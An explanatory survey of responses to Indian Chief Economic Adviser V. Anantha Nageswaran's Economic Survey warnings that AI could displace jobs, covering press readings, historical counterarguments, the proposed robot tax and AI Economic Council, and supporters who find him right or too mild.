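# Responses to V. Anantha Nageswaran's warnings about AI and jobs in India

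## What Nageswaran said about AI and jobs, and how the press first read it

V. Anantha Nageswaran is India's Chief Economic Adviser, the senior economist in its finance ministry. He took the post in January 2022 after working in private banking and teaching at business schools. His office writes the Economic Survey, an annual report on India's economy that the finance minister presents to Parliament just before the budget. The Surveys of January 2025 and January 2026 each included a chapter on artificial intelligence (AI), and in both Nageswaran and his staff warned that the technology could eliminate jobs India needs. He has since repeated the warning in speeches. Economists, IT companies and newspaper commentators have responded, disagreeing over whether he is too pessimistic or not pessimistic enough.

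Parliament does not vote on the Survey, and no ministry has to act on its advice. In his signed preface to the Ministry of Finance's *Economic Survey 2024-25* (2025), Nageswaran put some distance between the document and government policy by writing "I am responsible for the views expressed", and he invited readers to send his office their comments on those views. The Survey is still an official publication to which many people and organisations contributed. The acknowledgements thank the finance minister for her observations and list NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software and IT services industry, among the bodies that helped.

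### The chapter of January 2025

The Economic Survey's July 2024 edition covered AI only in "broad strokes", according to *Economic Survey*, The Secretariat's news report on the next edition. That edition had 26 pages on AI, in *Labour in the AI Era: Crisis or Catalyst?* (2025).

The chapter by Nageswaran's office opens with other organisations' figures on AI and jobs. The International Labour Organization had estimated that AI could fully automate nearly 75 million jobs worldwide, and economists at Goldman Sachs had estimated that nearly 300 million full-time jobs were exposed. In a survey by the business school IIM Ahmedabad, 68 per cent of Indian white-collar employees expected AI to automate their jobs partly or wholly within five years. The chapter then turns to the first Industrial Revolution, when wages often lagged behind productivity and many workers who lost their livelihoods took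 decades to find others. His office blames weak institutions as much as the machines for how long that hardship lasted.

On this account, India has less room for such a transition than most countries. It is a labour-surplus economy, with more people seeking work than there are productive jobs. To keep up with its growing workforce, it must create an average of 7.85 million non-farm jobs a year until 2030. Jobs lost to automation would add to that target, which is already hard to meet. A significant share of the country's IT workers do low-value tasks, which are the easiest to automate, and firms that want to cut costs have good reason to automate them.

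The chapter cites two news stories as signs that this had started, one about PhonePe, an Indian payments company that had cut 60 per cent of its support staff, and one about AI in the call centres of the Philippines. These are thin evidence of a trend, and the argument rests on the make-up of the workforce. The chapter also argues that job losses in one industry could spread to the rest of the economy, because Indian growth depends heavily on household spending and people without jobs spend less. If the worst projections came true, his office wrote, they could "set the country's economic growth trajectory off course".

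The chapter does not estimate the probability of that worst case. It argues that a government that prepares for mass displacement will have wasted some effort if it never comes, but one that is unprepared when it does come must manage the fallout with nothing in place. Nageswaran's office therefore held that policymakers should take any outcome with tremendous consequences seriously, "no matter how low the probability is". The chapter thus supports state action even though it treats the forecasts as probably exaggerated. It concludes that the effects on jobs may turn out well below the published estimates, but that complacency could still be very damaging.

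The chapter recommends that the state build three kinds of institution. Nageswaran's office took two of them from Andrew Haldane, a former chief economist of the Bank of England, and added one of its own.

- Enabling institutions teach people the skills that employers want and help them move into new jobs. For India the purpose is to get workers out of low-skill services and into medium- and high-skill work, where AI is more likely to assist them than replace them.
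- Insuring institutions protect people's incomes and well-being while they are between livelihoods. The chapter's examples are British: the National Insurance Act of 1911, the Beveridge Report of 1942, credit unions, and the housing that the Young Men's Christian Association offered in the nineteenth century.
- Stewarding institutions, the Survey's own addition, are public bodies that track new technology and prepare for its harms. They would work across sectors and press for transparency where AI affects people most closely, as in health care, health insurance and education. His office took care to say that stewarding did not mean restricting innovation.

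All of this takes years. According to the chapter, India had that time because AI was still too costly and unreliable to spread quickly.

The second half of the chapter is much more optimistic and describes augmentation, the use of AI to make workers more productive without replacing them. Researchers who studied customer support staff found that an AI assistant raised productivity by 14 per cent on average and by 34 per cent among new and less skilled workers. American banks employed more people after they installed cash machines, and tellers moved from clerical work to sales and advice. By 2016 robots had replaced only 10 in every 10,000 manufacturing jobs in India. Nageswaran's office even wrote that nothing in the history of technology points to machines replacing people.

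The closing pages repeat the warning and direct it at companies. According to the chapter, firms should introduce AI gradually and "handle it with sensitivity"; otherwise, public demand for intervention will be irresistible and the state will have to tax the profits they make by replacing workers. The chapter calls for a compact between government, business and universities to spread the gains.

Nageswaran summarised his view for reporters on 31 January 2025, the day of publication. According to Informist's *CEA calls on pvt sector to weigh AI benefits with social costs* (2025), he accepted that technology eventually creates more jobs than it displaces, but said, "What happens between now and eventually is critical." He said companies should weigh the benefits of AI against social costs that may stay hidden for a long time.

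### January 2026 and after

The finance minister tabled the next Survey on 29 January 2026, with the economy growing at an estimated 7.4 per cent, according to *Economic Survey 2025-26*, a summary by Bhanote (2026) for the research institute PRS. The Survey's AI chapter, *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, has a wider subject than the previous one. Much of it concerns computing power, data and safety, and jobs are one of several topics.

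The evidence on jobs had become less alarming. Nageswaran's office cited the Budget Lab at Yale University, which had found no discernible disruption in the American labour market, and a study of Denmark in which most workers benefited from AI. It also cited Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen as showing that job prospects differ little between occupations with high and low exposure to AI. That is a generous reading of their paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, which is best known for finding that employment fell among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. In the chapter, Nageswaran's office took "some reassurance in the near term" from these studies, especially for economies with plenty of labour.

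In the next paragraph, his office cautioned that gains from augmentation "have a ceiling" and that the period in which AI mostly helps workers may not last. The chapter is also blunter about IT services than its predecessor. Foreign firms that once sent India most of their routine work may no longer need to, which "risks hollowing out India's core value proposition if adaptation lags".

The bigger change is in the policy Nageswaran's office recommended. In 2025 it had asked for institutions to help workers cope with AI, but in 2026 it wanted AI introduced at a speed the labour market could bear. Rapid deployment might displace people faster than the economy could absorb them, and delay might trap firms in low productivity, so the question was "not whether to adopt AI, but how to pace its diffusion". The chapter proposes an AI Economic Council to manage that pace. The 2026 text is therefore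 milder about the evidence but goes further on policy.

The chapter also recommends that students start earning and learning in industry as early as class 11, the second-last year of school, because waiting until after graduation may no longer be feasible when AI outperforms educated beginners. It advises planners to look beyond office jobs to skilled trades that could absorb people, including nursing, elderly care, advanced electrical work and cooking.

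Nageswaran also spoke about beginners at the 2026 Indian Management Conclave, while discussing what business schools teach. He warned that AI was automating the routine entry-level work through which young managers had learned on the job, the Free Press Journal's *'Bottom Rungs Being Sawn Off'* reported. He wanted the schools to concentrate on judgement, decision-making and critical thinking, since employers would offer fewer chances to learn these. This worry is narrower than mass unemployment and arguably harder to dismiss, because total employment can hold steady while firms stop hiring people with no experience. Figures for the whole labour market, like those from Yale, would be slow to show that change.

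### Opposite headlines

Journalists disagreed about the 2025 chapter within hours of its release. The news site ThePrint carried two agency reports on it that day. The Press Trust of India's report, *AI impact on labour will be globally felt* (2025), opens with the warning to companies and the threat of a tax, and the rest of its headline calls the problem "magnified" for India. ANI's report, *India uniquely positioned to benefit from AI, outlines Economic Survey 2024-25* (2025), opens with India's advantages.

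Both agencies' accounts had a basis in the chapter. The Press Trust of India took its lead from the closing pages, where the problem is "magnified for India, given its size and its relatively low per ...". ANI took its lead from the summary on the first page, where India's young population and varied economy "position it uniquely to benefit from AI". The summary's next sentence makes that benefit depend on significant investment in education and skills. ANI quoted that sentence in its second paragraph, and the Press Trust of India quoted the whole passage at the end of its report.

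The Hindu gave the most hopeful reading. Its report *Economic Survey strikes optimistic tone on AI impact on labour in India*, a version of which also appeared as *Survey snubs AI impact on workforce, says skilling could put Indians ahead* (2025), called the document "upbeat". The opening paragraph supports this with two quotations, one about Indians staying a step ahead of technology and one about AI becoming "a force for augmenting employment". Both come from Nageswaran's preface, not the AI chapter. They appear in a passage about what India needs to be competitive, where the good outcome depends on "appropriate skilling and education for India's youth". The Hindu attributed the benefit to "harnessing AI", whereas Nageswaran had attributed it to a population educated well enough to keep up. Further down, the report does cover the decades of unemployment in the Industrial Revolution, the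 7.85 million jobs and the call for vigilance, so its text is more balanced than either headline.

The preface only partly supports an upbeat reading. Nageswaran introduced the AI chapter as a brave attempt at some hypotheses and wrote that it tentatively suggests that "some of the fears might be misplaced". But a few sentences later he wrote that policymakers in labour-rich countries "have to question whether AI is necessary".

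The government's own press release that afternoon, the Ministry of Labour & Employment's *By leveraging its young, dynamic, and tech-savvy population* (2025), was no clearer. It has six headlines. Most are about opportunity, but one calls India "particularly vulnerable to automation". The first sentence of the body text then warns of large-scale displacement, especially among middle- and lower-wage workers.

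That sentence still influenced coverage a year later. The headline of The Secretariat's *Economic Survey* (2026) announced no AI-led "job apocalypse" yet. The article described a "subtle shift in tone" from the 2025 edition, which it characterised as a warning of widespread displacement concentrated lower down the wage scale. The 2025 chapter contains no such forecast. It cites a Bank for International Settlements study of pay bands, which found that 45 per cent of jobs in the top quarter of American wages were exposed to AI. The tone did shift, but by less than a comparison with the press release suggests.

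Coverage of the 2026 Survey split in the same way, in one case within a single outlet. At 4:25 pm on 29 January, the trade site Storyboard18 published an alarmed report, *AI infrastructure risks pose threat to India’s IT job engine* (2026). Twenty-four minutes later it published a calm one, *AI has yet to trigger mass job losses, says Economic Survey 2025-26* (2026).

The calm report rests on the chapter's paragraph about early evidence and keeps the warning against complacency. The alarmed report leads with a worst-case global shock, worse than the 2008 financial crisis, and says the Survey put its likelihood at 10 to 20 per cent. No such figure appears in the AI chapter. The report also describes employment as responding less to growth than it used to, a result that Nageswaran's office estimated from American data and offered as an early signal for India. Outlook Business' *Economic Survey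 Flags Risks to India’s IT Cost Advantage* had better support for its concern, because it was based on the chapter's passage about India's IT services being hollowed out.

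## The case that he is too gloomy or would slow adoption

Few people have made this case against Nageswaran by name. Economists, IT executives and NASSCOM have argued that AI will create more work than it removes, but they were discussing AI in general, not answering him or the Survey. No direct reply from NASSCOM to either chapter has come to light, nor has a signed column in Mint or BusinessLine accusing him of gloom. The charges are that he ignores the history of technology, that he threatened companies with a robot tax (a tax on automation or on the profits from it), and that his AI Economic Council would slow adoption. Each still needs an answer because it has a serious argument behind it.

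### The argument from history

Mishra, Kedia and colleagues (2026) give the fullest Indian version of the first argument in *AI and Jobs*, a study for the Delhi think tank ICRIER. They write that steam engines, power looms, electricity, cars and the internet all eliminated particular jobs but never caused the permanent unemployment that people predicted. They expect generative AI to follow the same course. Machines replace some workers at first, but higher productivity then lowers costs, customers buy more, and firms end up hiring more people than they let go.

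Mishra and colleagues also argue that gloom itself does damage, by making employers cautious and young people pessimistic before they have looked for work. If they are right, a Chief Economic Adviser who keeps warning about jobs could help bring about what he fears. But the gloomy forecasters they name are Elon Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), not Nageswaran. In a footnote, they cite the 2026 Survey's AI chapter as offering a "similar balanced perspective".

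Their evidence comes from interviews with industry leaders and a survey of India's IT sector, conducted in ten cities between November 2025 and January 2026. The sample is 651 firms in the executive summary but 651 respondents in the method section. Some large companies had more than one respondent, so the number of firms must be smaller. The researchers asked mainly about the direction of change, not its size, so the answers can show that hiring slowed but not how many jobs were lost as a result.

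Mishra and colleagues found no sign of large-scale job losses. Hiring had slowed, mostly for beginners, while demand for skilled mid-level staff had risen and senior posts were fairly stable. Demand grew fastest in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software developers and statisticians. 44 per cent of firms expected no major change in employment in the near future, 28 per cent expected growth and 27 per cent expected a decline. Only 4 per cent had trained more than half their staff in AI skills.

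The study found that total employment in the sector kept growing, even though most business divisions reported a modest fall in the size of their teams. It also found a slowdown at entry level, which supports the worry Nageswaran expressed to business schools in September 2026.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the research. The authors thank its staff and say the idea came from discussions with two of them in January 2025. NASSCOM and several IT companies advised on the pilot questionnaire. ICRIER says it accepts no corporate money that comes with a mandate outside its own research agenda. OpenAI's sponsorship does not make the findings false, but OpenAI sells the technology being studied, and the respondents work for companies that have their own reasons to sound confident. The study is reasonable evidence that no collapse had happened by January 2026. The claim that new jobs will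 outnumber lost ones is a forecast based on history, which a survey of present conditions cannot test.

The IT industry's most detailed position is in the *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy*, which NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, produced in October 2025 with NASSCOM and the consultancy BCG. The roadmap's expert council included executives from Infosys, Tech Mahindra, LTIMindtree, IBM and Teleperformance. According to one of the forewords, by 2031 the technology sector could lose 1.5 million jobs or create up to 4 million.

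The figures behind that choice show a less dramatic gain. Technology services employed 7.5 to 8 million people in 2023. The roadmap projects that this will fall to 6 million by 2031 if India carries on as it is, or rise to 10 million if government, companies and universities act together. The higher projection is 2 to 2.5 million above the 2023 level, in line with the 2 million new jobs promised in the introduction. The two projections differ by 4 million, so the foreword seems to count jobs saved along with jobs added. Customer service, with 2 to 2.5 million workers, could shrink to 1.8 million or grow to 3.1 million.

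NITI Aayog's team also uses the historical argument that Indian workers once went on strike against office computers, and India went on to build a software industry. But the team does not assume that AI will turn out as well. It describes the fall to 6 million as both the business-as-usual case and the worst case, and it warns of "irreversible job losses" if India does not act in time. It proposes a national mission to teach AI skills in schools and universities and retrain the existing workforce. Nageswaran's office had asked for much the same nine months earlier, under the term "enabling institutions". The roadmap's forewords, summary and analysis of how AI disrupts work do not mention the Survey, so it is hard to call the roadmap a reply. Its position is closer to his than to the view that the market will solve the problem on its own.

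Industry leaders have sounded more relaxed in public. NASSCOM's president, Rajesh Nambiar, said in February 2026 that AI's benefits for employment would outweigh its harm to people and the climate, according to *AI’s positives outweigh human and climate impact* (2026). The next month, Tech Mahindra's chief executive, Mohit Joshi, told Fortune (2026) that "the demand for human labor will not go away". Both were speaking generally, and both have clients and investors to reassure. NASSCOM was less confident after Tata Consultancy Services laid off 12,000 employees, saying it expected further "transitions" over several months as companies reorganised. People Matters' *Nasscom warns of more layoffs, urges deeper collaboration to bridge skill gaps* took this to mean more job cuts.

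Aditya Sinha's *Return of Luddite Fears in AI Era*, a column published in the New Indian Express in February 2025, responds directly to the Survey. Sinha faults the 2025 chapter for "theoretical optimism", although his title suggests a charge of pessimism. He says the chapter assumes that institutions will cope, and that its solutions may "downplay the scale and speed of AI-driven changes". He also has some sympathy for the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed mechanised looms from 1811. In his account, they were fighting an economic change that had no place for them, not technology itself.

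Some of his examples are weak. He writes that COMPAS, a program that scores how likely offenders are to reoffend, is more consistent than judges, but a program can be consistently wrong. His criticism of the chapter is better. Nageswaran's office listed the institutions India needed and argued that there was time to build them, but gave no timetable.

Nageswaran answered the charge of gloom in a June 2026 interview with the news agency ANI, making many of his critics' arguments himself. In the version carried by Asianet Newsable, he said there was "far too much fear and far too little information about the AI threat". He blamed investment cycles and hype for much of the talk about job losses. He cited the familiar examples of cash machines and office computers, which had raised productivity and led to new kinds of work. He also said AI was helping professionals in fields such as radiology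 more than replacing them.

He did not withdraw the warning. In the same interview, he said AI could disrupt more than earlier technologies because it was "coming for both cognitive and skill-based jobs", and that the outcome would depend on how fast it spread. Mishra and colleagues similarly concede that their conclusions may need revisiting if the use of generative AI expands dramatically.

Nageswaran and the critics who find him too gloomy disagree less than the word suggests, because he is concerned with the years of transition, while the argument from history is about long-run employment. New jobs in the long run would do little to help someone who loses a job at 45 and reaches retirement before the new industries arrive.

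### Is the MBA era over?

ANI's June reports also carried Nageswaran's gloomiest-sounding remark, which Asianet Newsable's *Era of software jobs, MBA degrees is ending, says CEA Nageswaran* (2026) put in its headline. Business Today (2026) quoted him as saying that a globalising world had given an advantage to people with software, computer science or MBA degrees, "but that era is over". He urged young people to learn trades such as welding, plumbing and carpentry, which he said India had made unfashionable, along with soft skills for work that needs a human presence.

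In the quotation, Nageswaran attributes the old advantage to globalisation and gives AI as the reason to choose one skill over another. Some who responded conflated the two points. Dhananjay Sinha, in *India's Capital Deepening Problem*, took Nageswaran to be saying that AI had ended the era of engineers and MBAs. He called the statement "belated, cautious, but welcome nonetheless", and did not find it too gloomy.

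The economist Ajit Ranade wrote in a column for the Free Press Journal that Nageswaran had done "a great service" by telling parents and students something they did not want to hear. One experienced employee with AI tools can now do work that used to need dozens of new graduates, Ranade wrote, so the first effect may be "the silent closing of entry gates" rather than mass layoffs. But he still saw value in engineering and management degrees. He argued that a country still building railways, ports and water systems needs engineers, provided they learn about climate risk and project finance as well as concrete. He would send young people with management training into district planning offices, where the state badly needs people who can evaluate a project or run a procurement.

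Ranade was more sceptical about the trades. He argued that Germans respect a master electrician because guilds, licensing and wage bargaining have protected the occupation for more than a century. India has nothing comparable. An Indian welder may well work without a contract, insurance or a pension, and factory workers near Delhi had recently protested for a basic wage of about 20,000 rupees a month. For an Indian family, a degree also brings prestige, better marriage prospects and a way out of manual work, so an official's advice will not persuade parents to give it up.

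This objection is stronger than the general appeal to history because it addresses what Nageswaran advised. He may be right that AI cannot do a plumber's job, but that does not mean plumbing offers an Indian graduate a decent living. Ranade argues that this depends on labour institutions India has yet to build, and in that respect Nageswaran's advice was too hopeful.

### The robot tax

The second charge appeared mainly in headlines. The day after the 2025 Survey came out, Outlook Business' *As AI Displaces Jobs, is a Robot Tax Imminent in India?* set the chapter's warning beside Bill Gates's proposal that governments tax a robot as they tax the worker it replaces. The tax news site Taxscan ran a report by Adwaid, *India might Tax Companies Cutting Jobs Due to AI*. Its full headline also included "CEA", the abbreviation of Nageswaran's official title. On this reading, the finance ministry's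 senior economist had warned companies of a possible tax, and a firm thinking of investing in AI would have to allow for a tax of unknown size on whatever it gained.

In paragraph 13.66 of the 2025 Economic Survey, Nageswaran's office gave a closing warning to companies that introduce AI carelessly. The state would need money to compensate those who lose out, so it "has to resort to" taxing profits, an idea the paragraph credits to an IMF paper. The office warned that this "will leave everyone worse off" and would also hurt the country's growth potential.

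So he predicted the tax and presented it as a bad outcome that companies could still prevent. The paragraph contains no rate, date or recommendation to legislate. The Press Trust of India's report in ThePrint kept the sentence about everyone being worse off, and a reader who got that far would have understood that he considered the tax a bad outcome.

The headlines had some basis, though. When an official tells companies that his government will have no choice but to tax them unless they change their behaviour, his forecast is hard to distinguish from a threat. The idea is also vague, which makes it harder for companies to plan. If a bank gives its call-centre staff an AI assistant and hires fewer people the following year, some of its extra profit comes from better work and some from a smaller payroll, and the Survey's paragraph includes no method for separating the two. But the Survey binds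 no ministry, and Nageswaran thought such a tax would hurt everybody, both of which count against the charge that he was threatening companies.

Under the 2026 Survey's proposals, AI companies that earn substantial sums from Indian data would be expected to contribute to the domestic AI industry. One option is a payment towards research in proportion to that revenue. Replacing workers would not trigger the contribution. Others have gone further than Nageswaran and argued for taxing automation outright, as in BasisPoint Insight's *The Case For a Robot Tax* (2026).

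### The AI Economic Council

The third charge concerns the proposal that would change most for companies, which is for the council to "calibrate the pace of AI adoption". The 2026 Economic Survey lists this among the council's most urgent tasks. The council would work with private firms on a ten-year plan showing which jobs AI will affect, where displacement will be heaviest, and how many jobs AI will automate or augment. It would be separate from the AI governance body the electronics and IT ministry had already proposed. Nageswaran's office also wanted companies to file transparency reports and register AI products so that officials could see how fast the technology was spreading.

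Five principles would guide the council:

- AI must serve human welfare and economic inclusion. Every major deployment or policy proposal has to show a credible path to a net benefit, for example in jobs, productivity or public services.
- Policy must suit a labour market with many informal workers and thin safety nets. That means assessing the effect on workers in advance and having a plan for those who lose out.
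- Sequencing matters more than speed. The council might sort uses of AI into "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer", according to whether the data, skills, laws and labour market are ready.
- Skills policy ranks equally with technology policy, so education reform and retraining have to proceed alongside AI.
- Surveillance misuse, worker monitoring, algorithmic discrimination and opaque decisions need strict limits.

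Taken literally, the first three would reverse the usual burden of proof. A company can normally install software unless a law forbids it, but under these three it might first have to show a net benefit to society, and a council could tell it to wait. The chapter does not define a "major" deployment, or specify who would sit on the council or what would happen to a firm that ignored it. The council's remit is so wide that it extends to students who let chatbots do their thinking, since it must ensure that artificial intelligence does not come at the expense of human intelligence.

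A further problem is that much of the IT services industry's work is for foreign clients, and no council in Delhi can set how fast those clients adopt AI. If an Indian supplier has to defer a tool, the client can hire a supplier in another country or automate the work itself. The 2026 chapter's own warning about IT services points to the same danger. In a general overview, Mishra and colleagues list regulatory uncertainty among the sector's urgent problems.

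No executive or columnist seems to have attacked the council by name, and the published responses to the chapter were mostly friendly. The Pioneer's *AI Economic Council to calibrate adoption pace* and an explainer in Business Standard (2026) described the proposal neutrally. The consultancy Grant Thornton, in *Technology at the heart of India's economic outlook*, saw "clear opportunities for technology firms" in the Survey's emphasis on applied AI. An industry commentator quoted by the technology news site CIOL favoured "a federated regulatory approach", in which institutions build AI governance into their own operations. The commentator may have been asking indirectly for less central control, but did not object to the council.

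The one newspaper editorial among these responses, The Hans India's *India likely to handle AI-led disruption proactively*, was favourable. It noted that Indian IT had avoided the heavy layoffs at global technology firms. It also took the Survey as a sign that the government was already mapping displacement in sectors such as IT services, but the chapter only proposes that the council do this.

In paragraph 13.22 of the 2025 Survey chapter, Nageswaran's office wrote that stewarding does not mean restricting innovation or "dictating a narrow set of applications". This is weaker evidence than it looks that he does not want to slow AI down, because it concerns the stewarding institutions of 2025. The council of 2026 might be able to put a use of AI on hold, and even a temporary hold would restrict the company concerned.

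Paragraph 14.15 of the 2026 chapter supports him better, because its warning that delay may trap firms in low productivity shows that his office knew the risks of waiting. The chapter's timetable is also cautious, with coordination first, then capacity, and "binding policy leverage last". The chapter describes the council as a coordinating authority that "may be empowered" to classify uses of AI, which suggests that a "defer" classification would be advisory in the council's early years. Nageswaran's speeches since then don't suggest that he wants less AI either. In September 2026 he urged India to use it to raise labour productivity, according to the Free Press Journal's *India At Economic Inflection Point, Needs New Growth Strategy For AI Era*.

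The charge therefore misdescribes his aims, but it has some merit as a criticism of the proposal's design. Mapping the affected jobs would not slow adoption, and India could use the information. Sorting AI into three categories might slow adoption considerably, depending on the criteria. The chapter's four criteria all concern readiness: data, skills, law and the labour market's ability to adjust. They leave out the drawbacks of waiting, which paragraph 14.15 describes clearly, and the proposal sets no date by which the council must review a use it has deferred.

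## The case that he is right, or too mild

Writers who agree with Nageswaran have mostly tried to fill in details his office left out, such as which public body should do the stewarding. Those who find him too mild want the state to make companies do what he only asks of them, or to adopt the tax he hopes to avoid. Few in either group name him, and some were not discussing the Survey.

### Support for his caution

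One detailed response to the 2025 chapter came from the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. In *AI and the Future of Work in India*, Kumar and Narayanan accept the Survey's account of the danger and propose policies for two of the Survey's three kinds of institution.

Kumar and Narayanan's plan for enabling institutions draws on the economist James Bessen, who argues that a new technology needs widespread learning as well as an inventor. AI is changing so quickly that skills learned at one firm may be of little use at the next, so employers struggle to decide what those skills are worth. Kumar and Narayanan propose common standards, certificates that workers can show to a new employer, and more training on the job. The proposal for certificates is in tension with the chapter, in which Nageswaran's office warned that skills tied to one technology soon go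 out of date.

Kumar and Narayanan also explain why companies might not choose augmentation on their own. Drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, they argue that once automation is ahead, firms keep investing in it even when tools that assist workers would be more productive. Nageswaran's office had appealed to companies' sense of responsibility, whereas Kumar and Narayanan would offer them subsidies and tax exemptions for products such as a chatbot that advises farmers on pests and planting times. This is the better idea, because a company that automates slowly out of conscience can lose business to one that does not. But officials would first have to tell augmentation from automation, and the same chatbot might replace people who now advise farmers.

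Kumar and Narayanan nominate the India AI Safety Institute as the stewarding institution, though they admit it is still at a preliminary stage. Such institutes mostly test AI models, which would not show how many call-centre workers are about to lose their jobs. Kumar and Narayanan have no plan for insuring institutions, which would support people between jobs. They also say the Survey sees AI's costs as falling, but the chapter argued that high and rising costs gave India time to prepare. If costs are falling, India has less time than Nageswaran's office thought.

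In the 2025 chapter, Nageswaran's office asked whether AI was "a solution in search of a problem", and answered only that an innovation that might do great social harm has to be judged partly by that harm. Rajmohan (2025) takes up the question in *Impact of AI on White Collar Indian Work*, an article for Tech Policy Press. Rajmohan calls the chapter realistic and applies the anthropologist David Graeber's 2018 argument that much office work serves no purpose.

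According to the IIM Ahmedabad study that the chapter also cites, Indian companies are automating repetitive tasks, supervision and compliance. Rajmohan matches these with Graeber's "box tickers", "taskmasters" and "duct tapers" (people who fix problems that other pointless jobs create). Receptionists and security guards are safer because their employers want a person present. Rajmohan expects the new jobs, including reviewing what AI produces, to be pointless too.

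That challenges Kumar and Narayanan, who want government AI policy to require a "human in the loop". But Rajmohan's box tickers include translators and quality inspectors, whose work is useful even if software can do it. Even a pointless job pays a wage, and losing that wage in a labour-surplus economy is the harm Nageswaran's office had in mind.

Sridharan (2025), in *AI Tests India's Tech Model and Policy Vision*, contrasted the government's acknowledgement of fears about AI in the Survey with the IT industry's cheerful talk of retraining. He wrote just after Tata Consultancy Services announced its 12,000 layoffs. He worried that people who lost confidence in IT jobs would spend less on homes and cars, much as the chapter had argued about household spending. But his conclusion that disruption had "moved from forecast to fact" was premature, because the company attributed the cuts to mismatched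 skills, not AI.

The Centre for Responsible AI returned to the subject in October 2026 with a white paper. *AI導入でインドの若手雇用に危機、IITマドラス校が白書で警鐘* (Deshmukh, 2026) summarises The Hindu's report on it in Japanese. The centre's researchers think people early in their careers face the greatest risk, because resetting passwords, checking simple contracts and writing routine code used to teach them the judgement that senior jobs require. Nageswaran had told business schools much the same a month earlier, but the summary presents this as a general view and doesn't mention him. The researchers leave open whether companies will redesign junior jobs around supervising AI or hire fewer juniors.

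### Allies before and beyond the Survey

Some well-known technology figures shared the concern before Nageswaran's office wrote its chapter. The chapter's footnote 4 cites a letter by Rajiv Kumar, a former vice chairman of NITI Aayog; Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the software company Zoho; and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the technology think tank iSPIRT. They wrote it after the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called in March 2023 for a pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter supports Nageswaran's view but is not a response to it.

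Metro Vaartha's *Eminent faces warn of catastrophic consequences of AI for humanity* quotes the letter at length. The signatories believed AI could help a young country raise productivity and skip stages of growth, but could also "put millions of jobs at risk almost overnight". They wanted India to use the pause to draw up its own plan for AI.

They were more alarmed than Nageswaran's office, fearing catastrophe for humanity as well as job losses. They expected a pause by AI developers to give India time to prepare, whereas his office expected AI's cost and unreliability to do so. The developers did not pause in 2023. ThePrint reported that by 2026 Vembu was advising people to find their worth outside paid work, for instance in caring for children and the elderly or farming for the love of it. That advice may help people with savings, but it does not replace a lost salary.

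In July 2026, more than 200 economists signed an international statement on AI and work that, like Nageswaran, argued for preparing under uncertainty, though it was a general statement and not a comment on the Survey. "We cannot improvise our strategy and institutions in the middle of the transformation", they wrote, as quoted in Human Resources Director's *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies* (2026). According to Business Today's *Rare global appeal by 200 experts* (2026), the signatories held that uncertainty was itself a reason to start early, but they prescribed no specific reforms. The statement therefore supports his office on the need to prepare, though not on which institutions to build.

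### Letting the state set the speed

In *Artificial Intelligence and India's Industrial Strategy*, an essay for The India Forum, Sen (2026) wants the state to do more than Nageswaran has proposed. Sen does not name Nageswaran and mentions the 2026 Survey's AI chapter once, to say that its recommendations and those in other government papers are not closely aligned.

Sen calls technological unemployment the most immediate threat from AI. He expects growth to create new jobs eventually, but says the transition can take decades. In the meantime, there would be fewer entry-level jobs and many young people would move into gig work, while experienced employees who use AI well would earn more. He fears this would leave "a large underclass of insecure workers".

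Nageswaran would agree with most of that, but Sen proposes a different remedy. Sen wants the state to guide the market so that AI spreads no faster than India can control the displacement. Companies would have to refrain from replacing workers just to cut costs quickly. They could share the gains through shorter working weeks or loans that let employees buy company stock. Sen also wants legally binding rules for high-impact AI, with the electronics and IT ministry certifying its safety, whereas the 2026 Survey leaves binding measures until last.

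Sen thinks India is in a good position to bargain because the big AI companies want its data, skilled workers and customers. That gives the government some power over Google, but none over an American bank that stops sending its software work to Bengaluru. He also doesn't explain how officials would find the "optimal" speed, and the proposed AI Economic Council has the same problem.

### Taxing automation

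Nageswaran's office presented a tax on profits from replacing workers as something companies should try to avert. Abheek Barua, a former chief economist of HDFC Bank, wrote in a March 2026 column for BasisPoint Insight that labour-surplus economies should consider a robot tax as a deliberate policy. The column does not mention Nageswaran or the Survey.

Barua cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of American robots between 1990 and 2007, which found that automation reduced employment and wages and created few new tasks. He borrows their term "so-so innovation" for technology that replaces workers without generating much new work. He argues that AI companies may sell below cost to win a large market. That would remove the protection Indians should get from low wages, which give employers little reason to buy machines that cost more than workers. He doubts the social benefit of automating a textile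 production line, but would welcome AI in public administration, where it could free staff for new tasks.

Barua's best point is about pricing, because it gives a reason why firms might automate too much even in a poor country. The point would be weaker if AI became cheap to run, since the low price would then reflect the real cost. Barua doesn't give a tax rate or a way to decide which automation is excessive.

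The Swadeshi Jagran Manch, an economic group affiliated with the Hindu nationalist organisation RSS, had made a similar proposal in 2024, before either AI chapter. It asked the finance minister to tax "labour displacing technologies", ThePrint reported. The group said it wanted to raise money to retrain displaced workers, not to discourage technology. It also proposed tax incentives for industries that create more jobs relative to their output. Raising money for retraining conflicts with Barua's aim, because a tax that deters automation collects little revenue.

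Deciding what to tax is difficult. An inspector can count factory robots, but companies usually rent AI by subscription, and the same subscription might help an employee at one firm write faster and let another firm dismiss three people. Taxing subscriptions would also penalise firms that use AI to help their workers. Taxing the profits from replacing workers would require estimating how many people a firm would have employed without AI. Suppose one company buys AI and cuts its support staff from 100 to 60, while a new competitor opens with 60 people and the same software. Only the first would owe the tax, although both employ 60 people.

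Companies' own explanations would not be enough to establish whether AI caused their layoffs. Tata Consultancy Services denied that AI was to blame for its layoffs, and if a tax depended on the cause, every company would have a reason to do the same.

Ranjan (2026), in *India's AI Employment Paradox*, a general column, cites NASSCOM figures showing that the Indian technology industry's revenue grew by 6.1 per cent in the 2026 financial year and its workforce by 2.3 per cent. Revenue per employee therefore rose by nearly 4 per cent, but higher prices or a move into more valuable work could have caused that without any AI.

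Outlook Business says South Korea introduced a robot tax in 2017, but the industry source it quotes said the measure was not a direct tax on robots. South Korea instead reduced a tax break for companies that invested in automation. This approach doesn't require officials to count displaced workers, but it would do little about AI that companies rent.

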